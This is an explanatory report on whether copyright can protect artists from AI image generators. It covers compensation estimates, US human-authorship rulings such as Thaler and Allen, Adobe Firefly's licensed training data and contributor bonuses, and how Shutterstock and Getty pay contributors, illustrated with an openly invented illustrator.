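If Brandt had registered all 400 paintings in time and received $3,127 for each, she would get about $1.25 million, or roughly 33 years of income for the average member of the photographers' association. No developer could afford to pay every artist at that rate.

Stable Diffusion's two billion training pictures would cost $6 trillion at $3,000 each, or 4,000 times the Anthropic settlement. Even at the lowest statutory award of $200, they would cost $400 billion. If only 3% of the pictures qualified, the total at $3,000 each would still be $180 billion.

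A court would be unlikely to enforce such a sum. Martínez-Olguín cited an earlier ruling that multi-billion-dollar awards of statutory damages to a large class may violate the defendant's constitutional right to due process. A smaller developer would also go bankrupt long before it had paid the full amount. In practice, the size of any settlement over images would depend on how much the developer could pay.

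Slater (2025), in *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers*, starts from the developer's value instead. Stability AI was worth around $1 billion when Stable Diffusion became well known. If the company had sold everything and divided the proceeds equally among two billion pictures, each would have earned a single payment of 50 cents. At that rate, Brandt would receive $200. Slater, a consultant who spent 15 years in Google's public policy team, uses the 50-cent figure to argue that compulsory licensing would do little for individual artists.

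His figure is generous in one respect, because it allocates the company's entire value to artists and nothing to lawyers or middlemen. But it depends on three assumptions that could each be wrong.

The first is that every picture gets an equal share. Web datasets contain many product shots, logos and holiday photos, and most of their owners would never file a claim. If owners claimed only one picture in ten and the unclaimed money went to those who did claim, as it did in *Bartz*, each claimed picture would earn $5. A fund could also pay more for professional work, though someone would have to decide which pictures qualified.

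Slater also relies on the early value of one small company, Stability AI. Other developers have trained on many of the same pictures, and Google alone is worth more than a thousand times as much as Stability AI was then. Google's total value is a poor guide to what it would pay for pictures, because image generation is a small part of its business, but the industry as a whole could still afford far more than $1 billion.

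Finally, he assumes developers would pay only once. Artists lose income every year, and developers could pay them every year, as some stock libraries already pay their contributors for training. A developer might also train on a smaller, carefully chosen set of pictures and pay more for each one.

The table below shows how much these assumptions matter. The totals in the last three rows are invented.

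| Assumption | Total paid | Pictures sharing it | Each picture | Brandt's 400 paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *Bartz* rate for every picture | $6 trillion, once | 2 billion | $3,000 | $1.2 million |
| Slater's calculation | $1 billion, once | 2 billion | $0.50 | $200 |
| Only 3% of pictures qualify | $1 billion, once | 60 million | about $17 | about $6,700, if she registered them all in time |
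| A smaller, chosen set | $1 billion, once | 100 million | $10 | $4,000, if the developer chose them all |
| A yearly fee from the whole industry | $10 billion a year | 2 billion | $5 a year | $2,000 a year |

Brandt receives the most from a single $1 billion fund when most other artists get nothing. A smaller training set also gives the developer more choice over whom to pay. The developer could leave out an artist who asks for too much, or buy the whole set from one stock library.

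The yearly fee would reach the most people, but it would require the $10 billion a year shown in the table. If developers paid a tenth of their income from image generation, that income would have to reach $100 billion a year.

Even then, the fee would cover only part of a serious loss. Suppose Brandt earned $38,000 a year and lost 28% of it, the proportion by which sales of human-made pictures fell on the stock marketplace described earlier. She would lose $10,640 a year, and the $2,000 would replace less than a fifth of that. To replace all of it through equal shares, developers would have to pay about $27 a picture every year, or roughly $53 billion in total.

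## Refusing copyright to images made by AI

Copyright might also protect artists' jobs, because a client who wants exclusive rights to a picture has a reason to hire a person rather than use a generator. When a publisher commissions a painting of a hedgehog from Hanna Brandt, the invented watercolour illustrator, she owns the copyright and can sell it to the publisher. If the publisher types a request into a generator instead, nobody owns the copyright in the result under American law. The publisher can still put that picture on a cover, but so can anyone else.

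### Thaler v. Perlmutter

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought the main American case on whether a machine can be an author. He had built an AI system called the Creativity Machine and applied to register the copyright in a picture it made, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the machine as the author and claimed no creative part in the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and he sued its head, Shira Perlmutter.

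In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against him. It held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being", mainly because of the wording of the Copyright Act. Several of the Act's rules make little sense if the author is a machine. The length of a copyright usually depends on when the author dies, and an author's widow, widower or children can inherit certain rights. Applicants also have to give the author's nationality or home country.

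Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal. The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court did not endorse it and could still consider human authorship in another case.

IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) points out that the appeals court in Thaler's case did not decide how much a person must contribute when they use AI as a tool. This question matters more in practice, because Thaler said he had contributed nothing, whereas most clients at least type a description of what they want.

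### Prompts, drawings and edits

The current rules come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025. It concludes that a prompt does not by itself make the user an author, because the prompt conveys ideas and the generator largely determines how the picture expresses them.

To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The image included the cat and the pipe but not the detailed woodwork the prompt specified. The cat's breed, pose and expression were not in the prompt, and neither was the human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time.

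In the Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt hundreds of times does not make an image eligible for copyright, because each attempt only produces another random result and effort is not a basis for copyright. The Office compares prompting to commissioning. American courts have held that a client who gives an artist detailed suggestions does not become an author of the work.

Pamela Samuelson and two other law professors disagree, and told the Copyright Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should count as authorship. The Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer can be an author even though a machine makes the picture, because he poses the sitter and arranges the costume and scene. The Office replies that photographers have much more control over the result than people who write prompts do.

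People can copyright what they add to an AI image. The US Copyright Office will register creative edits, a creative arrangement of several AI images, or a person's own drawing if it remains visible in the output. In the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, for example, copyright covers the human-written text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual Midjourney images.

The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and asked a generator to turn it into a realistic "young cyborg woman". The output, *Rose Enigma*, kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems. The US Copyright Office registered it in 2023, but only for the parts of the drawing that were still visible, not for the realistic lighting and three-dimensional features.

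Ankit Sahni also started with his own work, a photograph of a sunset over a building, and had an AI app render it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, *Suryast*, because his photograph was not clearly visible in it and he had too little control over what the app did. He sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates suggests that he may have a stronger case than someone who only typed prompts, because the photograph was clearly his.

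### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

A Colorado court is considering whether writing enough prompts can make someone the author of an AI-generated image. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He entered prompts at least 624 times, chose an image, corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Copyright Office asked him to limit his claim to his own additions. He declined, the Office refused registration, and he sued in September 2024.

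Allen argues that the U.S. Copyright Office applies a double standard, because photographers can hold copyright in pictures that depend partly on chance. The Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) replies that he could probably have registered the picture if he had excluded the part Midjourney made.

Both sides have asked the judge to decide *Allen v. Perlmutter* without a trial. The law firm McBrayer expected a decision between April and September 2026. The case was still undecided in May, and no ruling appears to have followed. Even if Allen wins, the judge may only tell the Copyright Office to look more closely at how he made the picture.

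A broader win would make it easier for clients to own AI images without hiring an artist. They might not save much if they had to follow Allen's method, because 624 prompts at one minute each would take more than ten hours. But a court could accept far fewer prompts.

### The argument that this protects jobs

The novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow advocates using the human authorship rule to protect creative workers. He argues that media companies dislike paying artists but dislike others copying their products for free even more. If only human work can be copyrighted, those companies have a reason to keep hiring people.

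In the Lawfare article *On AI-Generated Works, Artists, and Intellectual Property*, Merkley (2023) also argues for refusing copyright to AI images. Merkley used to run Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used set of free licences. He proposes that everything AI makes enter the public domain immediately. He argues that because developers paid nothing for their training material, the public should be free to use what their models produce. He also warns that companies could otherwise generate and copyright every possible melody, then sue human musicians.

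Merkley is much less hopeful about artists' income. He expects nothing to replace the money they lose once ordinary creative software can do their work. His proposal would stop companies from owning AI images, but he does not predict that it would save many jobs.

The Copyright Office opposes any new legal protection for AI output on more limited economic grounds. It argues that a flood of such works could crowd out human ones, and that ownership would give companies another reason to produce them. The AI company Hugging Face told the Office that the prospect of copyright in the output drives very little innovation in generative AI, if any. This supports the Office's view that the industry needs no extra incentive. It also suggests a weakness in Doctorow's argument, because companies have invested heavily in generators, and many clients have used them, without copyright in the output.

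### Which clients need exclusive rights

The rule can create work for artists only where exclusive rights are worth more to the client than what the client saves by using AI. Suppose a commission costs $800 more than a generated picture. If a blog has a 1% chance of losing $5,000 because someone copies its illustration, exclusivity is worth about $50, so the blog will use AI. If a games company has a 10% chance of losing $1 million because others sell toys of its main character, exclusivity is worth about $100,000, and the company should hire a character designer.

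The table applies this reasoning to several kinds of work. Its last column is an estimate based on the law, not on a survey of clients.

| Use | Protection the client has without owning the AI image | Incentive to hire an artist |
|---|---|---|
| Main character in a film or game | Trade mark law may protect the name and some merchandise | Strong |
| Company logo | Trade mark law, whoever or whatever drew the logo | Weak to moderate |
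| Book cover | Copyright in human-made lettering and layout, if creative enough | Weak to moderate |
| Film background | Copyright in the film as a whole | Weak |
| Concept sketch | Secrecy, if the client never publishes it | Very weak |
| Blog picture or week-long advert | Little, but the picture soon loses its value | Very weak |

Refusing copyright to AI images would do little for many of the artists film studios hire, even though studios need exclusive rights more than most clients do. According to the Copyright Office, a human-made film remains protected even if it contains AI special effects or background art. Other people could copy a generated backdrop on its own, but not the film. A studio therefore has a better reason to keep its character designers than its background painters.

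Rivals may also have little reason to copy an AI image. A publisher who likes another publisher's AI-generated hedgehog can generate a similar one within seconds, so the first publisher loses little by not owning it. Some marketers may even welcome the rule. *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned* (Webber, 2026) presents the lack of ownership as good news for them, although the Court had only declined to hear a case and had not confirmed the rule.

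### How little human work is enough

A client who wants a copyright may need to add only a small amount of human work. The Supreme Court has called the level of creativity that copyright requires "extremely low". In Allen's case, the Office's examiner accepted that his changes in Photoshop added new creative authorship, even though most of the picture came from Midjourney. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025, and a year later its lawyers said it had registered thousands of works made using AI.

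When a person edits an AI-generated image, copyright covers only the human additions. If a publisher's designer generates a hedgehog, then paints a scarf on it and adds some toadstools, the publisher may own the copyright in the scarf and toadstools but not in the hedgehog. Rivals who wanted to copy the hedgehog would have to work out which parts the designer had added. Most would find it safer to generate another one, so even narrow protection could deter copying.

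The rule gives people who can draw an advantage over people who only write prompts. A publisher could pay Brandt for a pencil sketch and finish it with a generator, as Kashtanova did with *Rose Enigma*. The publisher could then buy the copyright in whatever parts of her sketch were still visible. But a sketch takes less time than a finished watercolour and would probably earn her less.

Newer tools may weaken the rule further. Midjourney lets users select one area of a picture and regenerate it, for example to replace a trail through a meadow with a stream. The Office says people who control the placement of individual elements in this way may qualify for copyright. It also says prompts alone might be enough one day if users gain much more control over the result. But tools that automatically rewrite prompts could reduce users' control and make copyright harder to claim.

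### Undisclosed use of AI

Clients can also claim copyright in an AI image without admitting how they made it. The Copyright Office handles about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it. Allen's application did not mention AI. The Office learned that he had used Midjourney only because his picture had attracted national press coverage, which few book covers do.

Courts presume that a copyright registration is correct, so someone accused of copying a picture would have to challenge its registration. Lying to register a picture is still risky, because a court can invalidate the registration if the owner knowingly claimed material that someone else had made. A defendant in an expensive lawsuit could demand the picture's drafts and prompts. That threat should matter to a company with a valuable character, but much less to a publisher that never expects to sue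 over an illustration.

### Countries that grant protection

The countries whose laws the Copyright Office reviewed in January 2025 broadly agreed that copyright requires a human author, but some were more willing to recognise the person using the generator as the author. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion. He had chosen more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments, which the court saw as evidence of his own intellectual effort. The decision does not bind other Chinese courts.

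Japan's guidelines take account of the detail in the prompts, the number of attempts, the user's selection from the results and any later corrections. South Korea is closer to the United States and protects only what a person adds, changes or creatively arranges. India's copyright office registered *Suryast* in 2020 with the AI app as a co-author, but issued a notice of withdrawal a year later.

British law, as written, goes furthest in protecting works with no human author. It gives computer-generated works fifty years of protection, and the rights go to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work. Parliament passed this rule in 1988, long before modern generators, and no court had applied it to AI by the time of the government's 2022 review. The government asked for views on the rule again in December 2024.

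These differences between countries could reduce the incentive to hire artists. A games company that sells mainly in China might be able to protect an AI-generated character there that anyone could copy in the United States. A company that needs protection in every country would still be safer with a human designer.

### Whether clients have changed their behaviour

There is no good evidence so far that clients hire more artists because they cannot own AI images. The losses described earlier occurred even though American law did not protect purely AI-made pictures. The Copyright Office published guidance on the subject in March 2023. The stock marketplace admitted AI images a few months later, and sales of human-made pictures still fell. Buyers of stock pictures rarely get exclusive rights, so the rule would probably make little difference to them.

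The fall in freelance work is a bigger problem for the argument, because clients who commission a logo or illustration often want to own it. However, many clients may not have known about the copyright rule when image generators first appeared, and the fall might have been larger if they could have owned the AI images.

To see whether refusing copyright affects demand for artists, researchers could compare demand for character designers and blog illustrators before and after the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance. They would have to account for other differences between the two groups, such as union limits on AI use in film and games.

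## Adobe Firefly, a generator trained on licensed images

Adobe, the company behind Photoshop, launched Firefly in 2023 as the safe choice for businesses such as publishers, saying it had trained the model only on pictures it had the right to use. If permission is what artists need, those whose work went into Firefly should be better off than those whose work was taken from the web to train Stable Diffusion.

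### Where the pictures came from

Adobe says it trained the first commercial version of Firefly on images from Adobe Stock, openly licensed images and images whose copyright had expired. Adobe Stock is the company's stock library, where photographers and illustrators offer their pictures for sale. RedShark News' *Adobe Stock at 10* reported that the library held more than 366 million images in 2025. That is less than a fifth of the two billion images used to train Stable Diffusion.

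Adobe promises in *Our Approach* that it does not collect training pictures from the web and has never trained Firefly on its customers' files. It calls other developers' unlicensed collection of pictures unfair to creators. The document does not give the share of the training data that came from each source.

### What contributors agreed to

Contributors keep their copyright and grant Adobe a licence. Under the contract that took effect in June 2024, the licence is worldwide, perpetual and royalty-free (Adobe, 2024). It lets Adobe sell the pictures to customers and use them for "developing new features and services". Adobe says its terms allow it to train Firefly, and this phrase is the most likely basis for that claim.

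Adobe (2018) had used the same phrase in its contract almost five years before Firefly appeared, when few illustrators could have guessed that a new feature might generate images. As soon as Adobe announced the generator, the programmer Simon Willison, in *Adobe made an AI image generator*, expected complaints from artists who had not foreseen this use of their work. Artists soon began to complain. One photographer, ivank11134774 (2024), in *Firefly training on contributor images*, objected on Adobe's forum that the contract did not mention generative AI.

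Adobe offers contributors no way to opt out of training. In a 2025 forum thread, *Contributors cannot opt out of AI ML training*, a volunteer replied that contributors could delete their pictures. If Hanna Brandt, the invented watercolour illustrator, had put her 400 paintings in Adobe Stock, she could remove 100 of them every 90 days, or all of them after 90 days' notice, but she would lose her sales there.

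Removing the paintings would not change a model that Adobe had already trained. The contract is unclear about future models. Licences granted to Adobe before the removal survive, but the contract also limits Adobe mostly to archiving and reference after a contributor leaves.

### A bonus at Adobe's discretion

The contract promises contributors payment only when Adobe sells a licence to their work, so Adobe owes them nothing for training. It has still paid a bonus every September since 2023. Hayward (2023), in *Announcing bonus payment for Adobe Firefly training*, told contributors that the payment was not guaranteed and that Adobe would decide the amount. The rules have changed since then:

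| Bonus | Work that Adobe counted | Sales that Adobe counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | All images it had ever approved from the contributor | June 2022 to June 2023 |
| 2024 | Images approved from June 2023 to June 2024, and all approved videos | June 2023 to June 2024 |
| 2025 | Work "considered for training" from June 2024 to June 2025, including AI-generated content | June 2024 to June 2025 |
| 2026 | Work "considered for training" from June 2025 to June 2026, including AI-generated content | June 2025 to June 2026 |

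Adobe (2024) therefore counted a picture for the second bonus only if it was new. If Brandt had uploaded all her paintings before June 2023 and then stopped, she would have received one bonus in 2023 and nothing the next year, even though Firefly could keep using what it had learned from them. The later rules may or may not include older pictures.

In 2023, Adobe's bonus formula gave more weight to sales than to the number of pictures. The Microstock Life Wrap, a newsletter for contributors, quotes Adobe calling sales "a useful proxy for the demand and usefulness" of an image. But a picture that sells well may not be very useful for training a model. The formula also works against artists who lose sales to AI. If a publisher generates hedgehogs in Firefly instead of buying Brandt's, her sales fall, and so does her share of the bonus unless other contributors lose as much.

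The payments appear to be small. The highest figure for 2025 that RedShark News found in forums was about $400 for 10,000 photographs, or four cents each. At that rate Brandt would receive $16 a year, and paying for every image in the library would cost Adobe about $15 million. One contributor reported receiving $1 in 2024 for more than 25,000 AI-generated items. In 2026 Adobe gave people who had received a bonus three months to withdraw as little as $1, instead of the usual minimum of $25, which suggests that many of them had been paid very little.

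By comparison, a contributor earns at least 33 cents each time a customer licenses a picture under one of Adobe's large subscriptions, according to Adobe's *Royalty rates for content*. When Adobe announced the second bonus, it told contributors that this ordinary income already "covers Firefly training", but contributors would have earned the same royalties if Adobe had never trained a model. Adobe also pays some contributors extra through "Missions", in which it asks selected people for the kinds of pictures it needs.

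### AI images in the training data

In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI images, including some from Midjourney. Adobe had often contrasted Firefly's training data with its rivals' but had never made clear that it included such images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024). The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* reports that AI images made up about 5% of the data. They came from Adobe Stock, which lets people sell AI images. Shibu reports in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* that Adobe also paid the training bonus to people who had submitted them.

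A spokesperson replied that Adobe checks every stock image for trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names, according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training*. The checks may have missed some names, as Creative Bloq quotes a social media post saying that many of the AI images still carried artists' names from the original prompts. Some of those artists are suing Stability AI and Midjourney in *Andersen*.

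In Axios' *Adobe struggles to stay creator-friendly in AI push* (2024), Adobe says it cannot practically tell whether a training picture involved generative AI, because people now use it at so many stages of their work. That is a fair point about retouched photographs. But Adobe now lists AI-generated content separately in its bonus rules, so it can evidently identify some of these images and could exclude them from training.

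Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet says the AI-generated images in Firefly's training data probably do not make it riskier for customers. However, she told Bloomberg that they do undermine the idea that Firefly differs from its competitors (Berkman Klein Center, *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images*, 2024).

Suppose Brandt never joined Adobe Stock, but Midjourney trained on her paintings without her permission. Someone uses Midjourney to make a watercolour of a badger and sells it through Adobe Stock, and Adobe trains Firefly on the image. Adobe has the seller's permission, but the seller had no right to give permission on Brandt's behalf. If the image doesn't copy any of her paintings, Adobe has probably not infringed her copyright.

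According to The Decoder, Midjourney's terms forbid people to train other models on its pictures. Adobe (2026) has a similar rule for pictures made with Firefly. Many artists would like to forbid the same use of their own work.

The 5% matters more for Adobe's promise than for artists' income, because Firefly would probably produce much the same pictures if it had been trained without those images. The promise also applies only to Firefly. In December 2025 the author Elizabeth Lyon sued Adobe, alleging that it had trained SlimLM, a small language model for working with documents, on a dataset that included pirated books.

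### Lawful, consented and paid

"Clean" training data could mean that the developer broke no law, that the artists agreed to the training, or that they earned money from it. Firefly meets these standards for only some artists.

| Whose work | Lawful? | Did they consent? | Are they paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor who joined Adobe Stock before Firefly | Probably, under the contract | To a broad licence that did not mention AI training | A bonus, if Adobe chooses to pay one |
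| Contributor who takes part in a Mission | Yes | Yes, if Adobe explains the purpose | An additional payment |
| Artist whose work reached Firefly only through Midjourney images | Probably, if those images copied nothing | No | No |
| Painter whose copyright has expired | Yes | No | No |

Few people would object to training on the work of a painter who died in 1850. Training on the work in the first row is harder to judge because those artists are alive and sell pictures in the same market as Firefly. They signed a contract, but most had no reason to think they were agreeing to train a competitor, and Adobe has not since given them a separate choice about training.

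The difference between a licence and a choice also matters when reading surveys of artists. In a consultation that ended in 2025, the British government asked how copyright law should treat AI training. Woodbridge and O'Hare report that 88% of those who answered through its website wanted developers to be required to get a licence in all cases. Only 3% supported the government's preferred plan, which would have let developers train on works unless the owner opted out. Adobe already does what the 88% asked for, at least for its stock pictures, but its contributors cannot opt out, so in practice they have less control than the government's plan would have given them.

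### The indemnity for business customers

Adobe also promises some business customers that it will defend them and pay if someone sues over a picture made with Firefly. Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, said in the company's marketing material that it could do this "because we know where we got it". This promise, called an indemnity, is a large part of Firefly's appeal to companies that worry about lawsuits.

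Under its April 2026 terms, Adobe covers legal claims over Firefly images only for teams and enterprises on certain plans, so a freelance designer with an ordinary subscription is not covered. Adobe does not pay for claims that arise from editing an image, even with its own software, or from combining it with other material. The terms limit Adobe's liability to $10,000 per image or claim, while an American court can award up to $150,000 for one infringed work.

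Contributors, in turn, must cover the losses of Adobe and its customers if their pictures lead to a claim. The clause sets no upper limit on what they owe, and Adobe can deduct the money from their earnings.

Since May 2026, Adobe's indemnity has also covered pictures and videos made with Google's and OpenAI's models under some business licences (Adobe, 2026). Adobe did not choose the training data for those models, so Rao's explanation cannot apply to them. Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) excludes any picture that the customer should have known was likely to infringe. Customers can no longer take an indemnity as a sign that the artists gave permission, only that Adobe is willing to bear some of the legal risk.

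### Rival models inside Firefly

"Firefly" is now also the name of an app that includes other companies' generators. In November 2026, Adobe (2026) advertised models from ByteDance, Google, Kling and OpenAI, among others. Users can pick a model or let Adobe's AI agent pick one.

In Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'*, Adobe distinguishes its own Firefly models, which it trains only on content it has the right to use, from the Firefly app, where users can also select rivals' models. A critic in Creative Bloq's *Adobe Firefly was supposed to be the safe AI option* accepts the distinction but wants Adobe to display it when the user generates a picture, because the Adobe name may reassure people who have selected a rival's model.

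The change also suggests that many customers care about more than the source of the training data. In 2024 the Adobe executive Scott Belsky told Axios that he expected demand for commercially safe models to rise. Two years later, Adobe's customers can use the same subscription to generate pictures with models that are not marketed as commercially safe.

### Why a licensed model can still replace artists

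Firefly is the clearest example in an argument against relying on copyright to protect artists' jobs:

1. If artists win every case about training, developers will have to obtain permission.
2. Some companies already have permission to use very large collections, or own the pictures themselves.
3. A good enough model trained on those pictures can produce the hedgehog that a publisher would have commissioned.
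4. The publisher chooses on price and quality, so the illustrator loses the job even though nobody infringed her copyright.

Slater, the former Google policy adviser, argues in general terms that a company that wants to maximise profit will use a good model whether or not its developer licensed the training data. The company may even be in the creative industries. A record label, for instance, could train a generator on its own catalogue and stop paying for studios and musicians.

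Disney is suing Midjourney for copying its characters. It is also working with Adobe on custom models based on Firefly for its creative teams, according to gen-ai.news' *Disney bets on Adobe's Firefly to create brand-safe AI models* (2026). Seyfferth (2026), in *Adobe wird offizieller KI-Partner von Disney*, reports that the partnership extends to Disney's theme parks, its studios and the sports broadcaster ESPN. In 2024, Belsky described such models as versions of Firefly trained on a company's own characters and style. Disney owns a large archive of drawings that it could use to train them.

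Adobe rejects the idea that AI will replace creative workers. Karen Robinson, a senior vice president, told Fear (2026) in *How Adobe is protecting its creatives from AI theft*, "A universe in which AI replaces folks? I don't see it." But some work can disappear even if the profession survives, and Adobe has noted that AI is taking over smaller projects.

*ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum, reaches a similar conclusion, though it is more critical of developers. It accepts that they have appropriated artists' work unethically and that AI threatens artists' livelihoods, but argues that copyright is a poor way to secure consent, credit and pay. Lawsuits are slow, expensive and unpredictable, so they favour companies that can afford to wait. Even if developers end up paying, the studios, publishers and libraries that control the rights may keep the money.

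The essay also warns that stronger copyright could hurt artists directly, because rules written to protect creative industries could make it legally riskier to create anything. It calls this "ouroboros copyright", after the mythical snake that eats its own tail. It adds that paying only artists would be unfair to others whose labour goes into AI, such as data labellers.

Paying artists for training does not solve the problem of competition either. Matthew Lane, a policy consultant, argues this in Techdirt's *AI Will Never Fit Into A Licensing Regime*, where he imagines artists earning "five cents a month" while they compete with a faster and cheaper machine. The bonus Brandt might get from Adobe is larger, at $16 a year, but a publisher would have paid her many times that for a single cover.

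### What the right to refuse could change

Artists who want developers to need permission can reasonably reply that requiring it could still reduce or delay displacement, even though it would not prevent displacement altogether.

A right to refuse lets illustrators demand more than a fee. An illustrator could license her pictures on the condition that the developer blocks prompts containing her name, pays her every year, or does not sell the model to her clients. If most illustrators insisted on such terms, developers would have to accept them or do without recent professional work. Adobe did not have to negotiate because its existing contract with contributors had a clause vague enough to cover AI training. A law requiring specific consent to AI training would force Adobe to go back to its contributors and ask.

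The right to refuse would help contributors most if they acted together. Brandt's 400 paintings make up roughly one 900,000th of the images in Adobe Stock, so the company would hardly notice if she alone refused. Adobe could also make consent a condition of selling through the library, and contributors who depend on those sales might feel obliged to agree. Companies that own their images outright would not need to ask for consent.

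Permission also costs money, which should make AI pictures more expensive and keep some developers out of the market. Higher prices could save some sales of stock pictures while making no difference to commissions. Bria, which trains its generators on licensed pictures, charges about four cents an image. Even at ten times that price, a generated book cover would cost almost nothing compared with a commission. Stock pictures are much cheaper than commissions, and a contributor may earn only 33 cents from a sale.

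Slater warns that only the largest companies could afford licences. Artists would then have fewer firms to sell to and less bargaining power. But less competition among developers could also raise the price of AI pictures, which would help illustrators. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

Requiring permission may help artists most by giving them time. In the earlier example, Brandt lost $10,640 a year to AI. If the requirement delayed that loss by two years, she would keep about $21,000, more than a thousand times the yearly bonus she might get from Adobe. Two years could be enough to find clients who want handmade work, or to retrain.

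The delay would be that long only if licensed generators weren't good enough for her clients to use in the meantime. They may already be good enough, four years after the first popular image generators came out.

### How good licensed generators are

The best public comparison is a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. People see two pictures made from the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, which raises the winning model's score. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time.

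Firefly was not among the 165 models in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* in late September 2026. Bria's entries give the nearest indication of how it compares, and the best of them, released in October 2025, came 111th.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, the leader | September 2026 | 1195 |
| FLUX.1 [pro] | August 2024 | 890 |
| Bria's best model | October 2025 | 880 |
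| Midjourney v7 Alpha | April 2025 | 878 |
| OpenAI's DALL·E 3 | September 2023 | 776 |
| OpenAI's DALL·E 2 | September 2022 | 542 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 455 |

These scores support the claim that licensed models are weaker. Based on them, people would be expected to prefer the leader's picture to Bria's about six times out of seven. Bria was about two years behind, roughly level with the best models of August 2024. If every developer had to use licensed data now, and none could do better than Bria, clients would notice the difference, and some would probably hire an illustrator for work that the leading models can do and Bria's cannot.

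But judging by the same scores, such a rule is unlikely to bring back the work artists have already lost. Bria's model should beat DALL·E 2 in about seven of eight comparisons, and freelancers on Upwork were already losing jobs and income in the months after DALL·E 2 and an early version of Midjourney appeared. A client who was satisfied with AI images in 2022 would also be satisfied with what a licensed generator makes now.

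The gap may also have little to do with permission. Bria is far smaller than OpenAI and Google, which can spend much more on computing and researchers. Midjourney v7 Alpha ranked no higher than Bria, even though Midjourney uses unlicensed pictures. The ranking cannot separate the effect of training data from the effect of a company's resources. If the law required permission, the largest developers would put their money into licensed models, which would probably improve quickly.

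## How stock libraries pay contributors, and what payment does to sales

Adobe decides each year whether to pay its contributors for training, and how much. Other companies have committed to a formula. Shutterstock and Getty Images, two large rivals of Adobe Stock, share revenue from training data or from a generator with their contributors. The startup Bria pays according to how much each picture seems to have influenced an output. A formula gives contributors a firmer claim than a yearly bonus like Adobe's, but payment may change the prices a library charges, and therefore how many pictures its contributors sell.

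### Shutterstock pays by volume

Shutterstock has sold datasets since July 2021. Each is a themed collection of pictures with their keywords and descriptions, and the customer may use it only to train machine-learning models. OpenAI was an early buyer, and Shutterstock first paid contributors for those sales in late 2022.

The October 2024 version of Shutterstock's help page gives the formula. An average of 20% of what customers pay for data goes to contributors through a Contributor Fund, and each person's share depends on how much of the purchased data is theirs:

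payment = 20% × data revenue × (contributor's items in the datasets ÷ all items in the datasets)

Suppose a developer pays $1 million for 50 million pictures, including 400 paintings by Hanna Brandt, the fictional watercolour illustrator. Contributors receive $200,000, or 0.4 cents a picture, so Brandt gets $1.60. The formula pays the same for a snapshot as for a painting that took a week.

Brandt could not check the calculation because Shutterstock contributors' accounts do not list the pictures in each dataset. Payment is also delayed. It comes every three to six months, according to *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?*, a help page from TurboSquid, a 3D model library in the same group.

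The best figures on payments are from 2023. The photographer Robert Kneschke collected payout figures and found a median of $0.0069 a picture, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). At that rate, Brandt would have received $2.76. Kneschke multiplied the median by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's library and estimated a total of about $4.24 million. At a 20% royalty, that implies about $21 million in data sales.

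Sales have probably grown since then. RightsTech's *The Silent Collapse* (2025), which repeats another trade site's figures, puts Shutterstock's AI licensing revenue at $104 million of its $935 million total revenue in 2024, and gives a projection of $250 million for 2027. A fifth of $104 million, shared equally among 615 million images, would be 3.4 cents each, or about $14 for Brandt's 400 paintings. One Adobe contributor reported a similar amount for 2025, four cents an image.

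An ordinary sale pays a contributor much more than the use of a picture for training. In an example from Shutterstock's guide to earnings, a customer with a subscription for ten pictures a month pays $4.90 for each, and the contributor gets a percentage of that. If Brandt's rate were 20%, she would earn 98 cents from one sale, as much as the median training payment on 142 pictures. At that rate, a contributor who lost a few sales to AI would need hundreds of pictures in the datasets to make up for them.

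Shutterstock, unlike Adobe, lets contributors keep their work out of future datasets. Like Adobe, it first relied on a contract clause about new features and products, but it added an opt-out setting in January 2023. Only about 1% of contributors had used the setting when Shutterstock described its approach to ethical AI. Some contributors may be content with the payments, and others may not know about the setting or may see no point in refusing alone. A refusal rate of 1% puts no pressure on Shutterstock to pay more.

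### Getty shares what its generator earns

Getty Images trained its own image generator with the chip company NVIDIA, using about 200 million licensed pictures. Andrea Gagliano of Getty told AIwire (2025) that contributors receive a "percentage of revenue here into eternity", so the amount depends on how much the generator earns. Getty also described the payment as an ongoing royalty in a 2025 submission to the US government.

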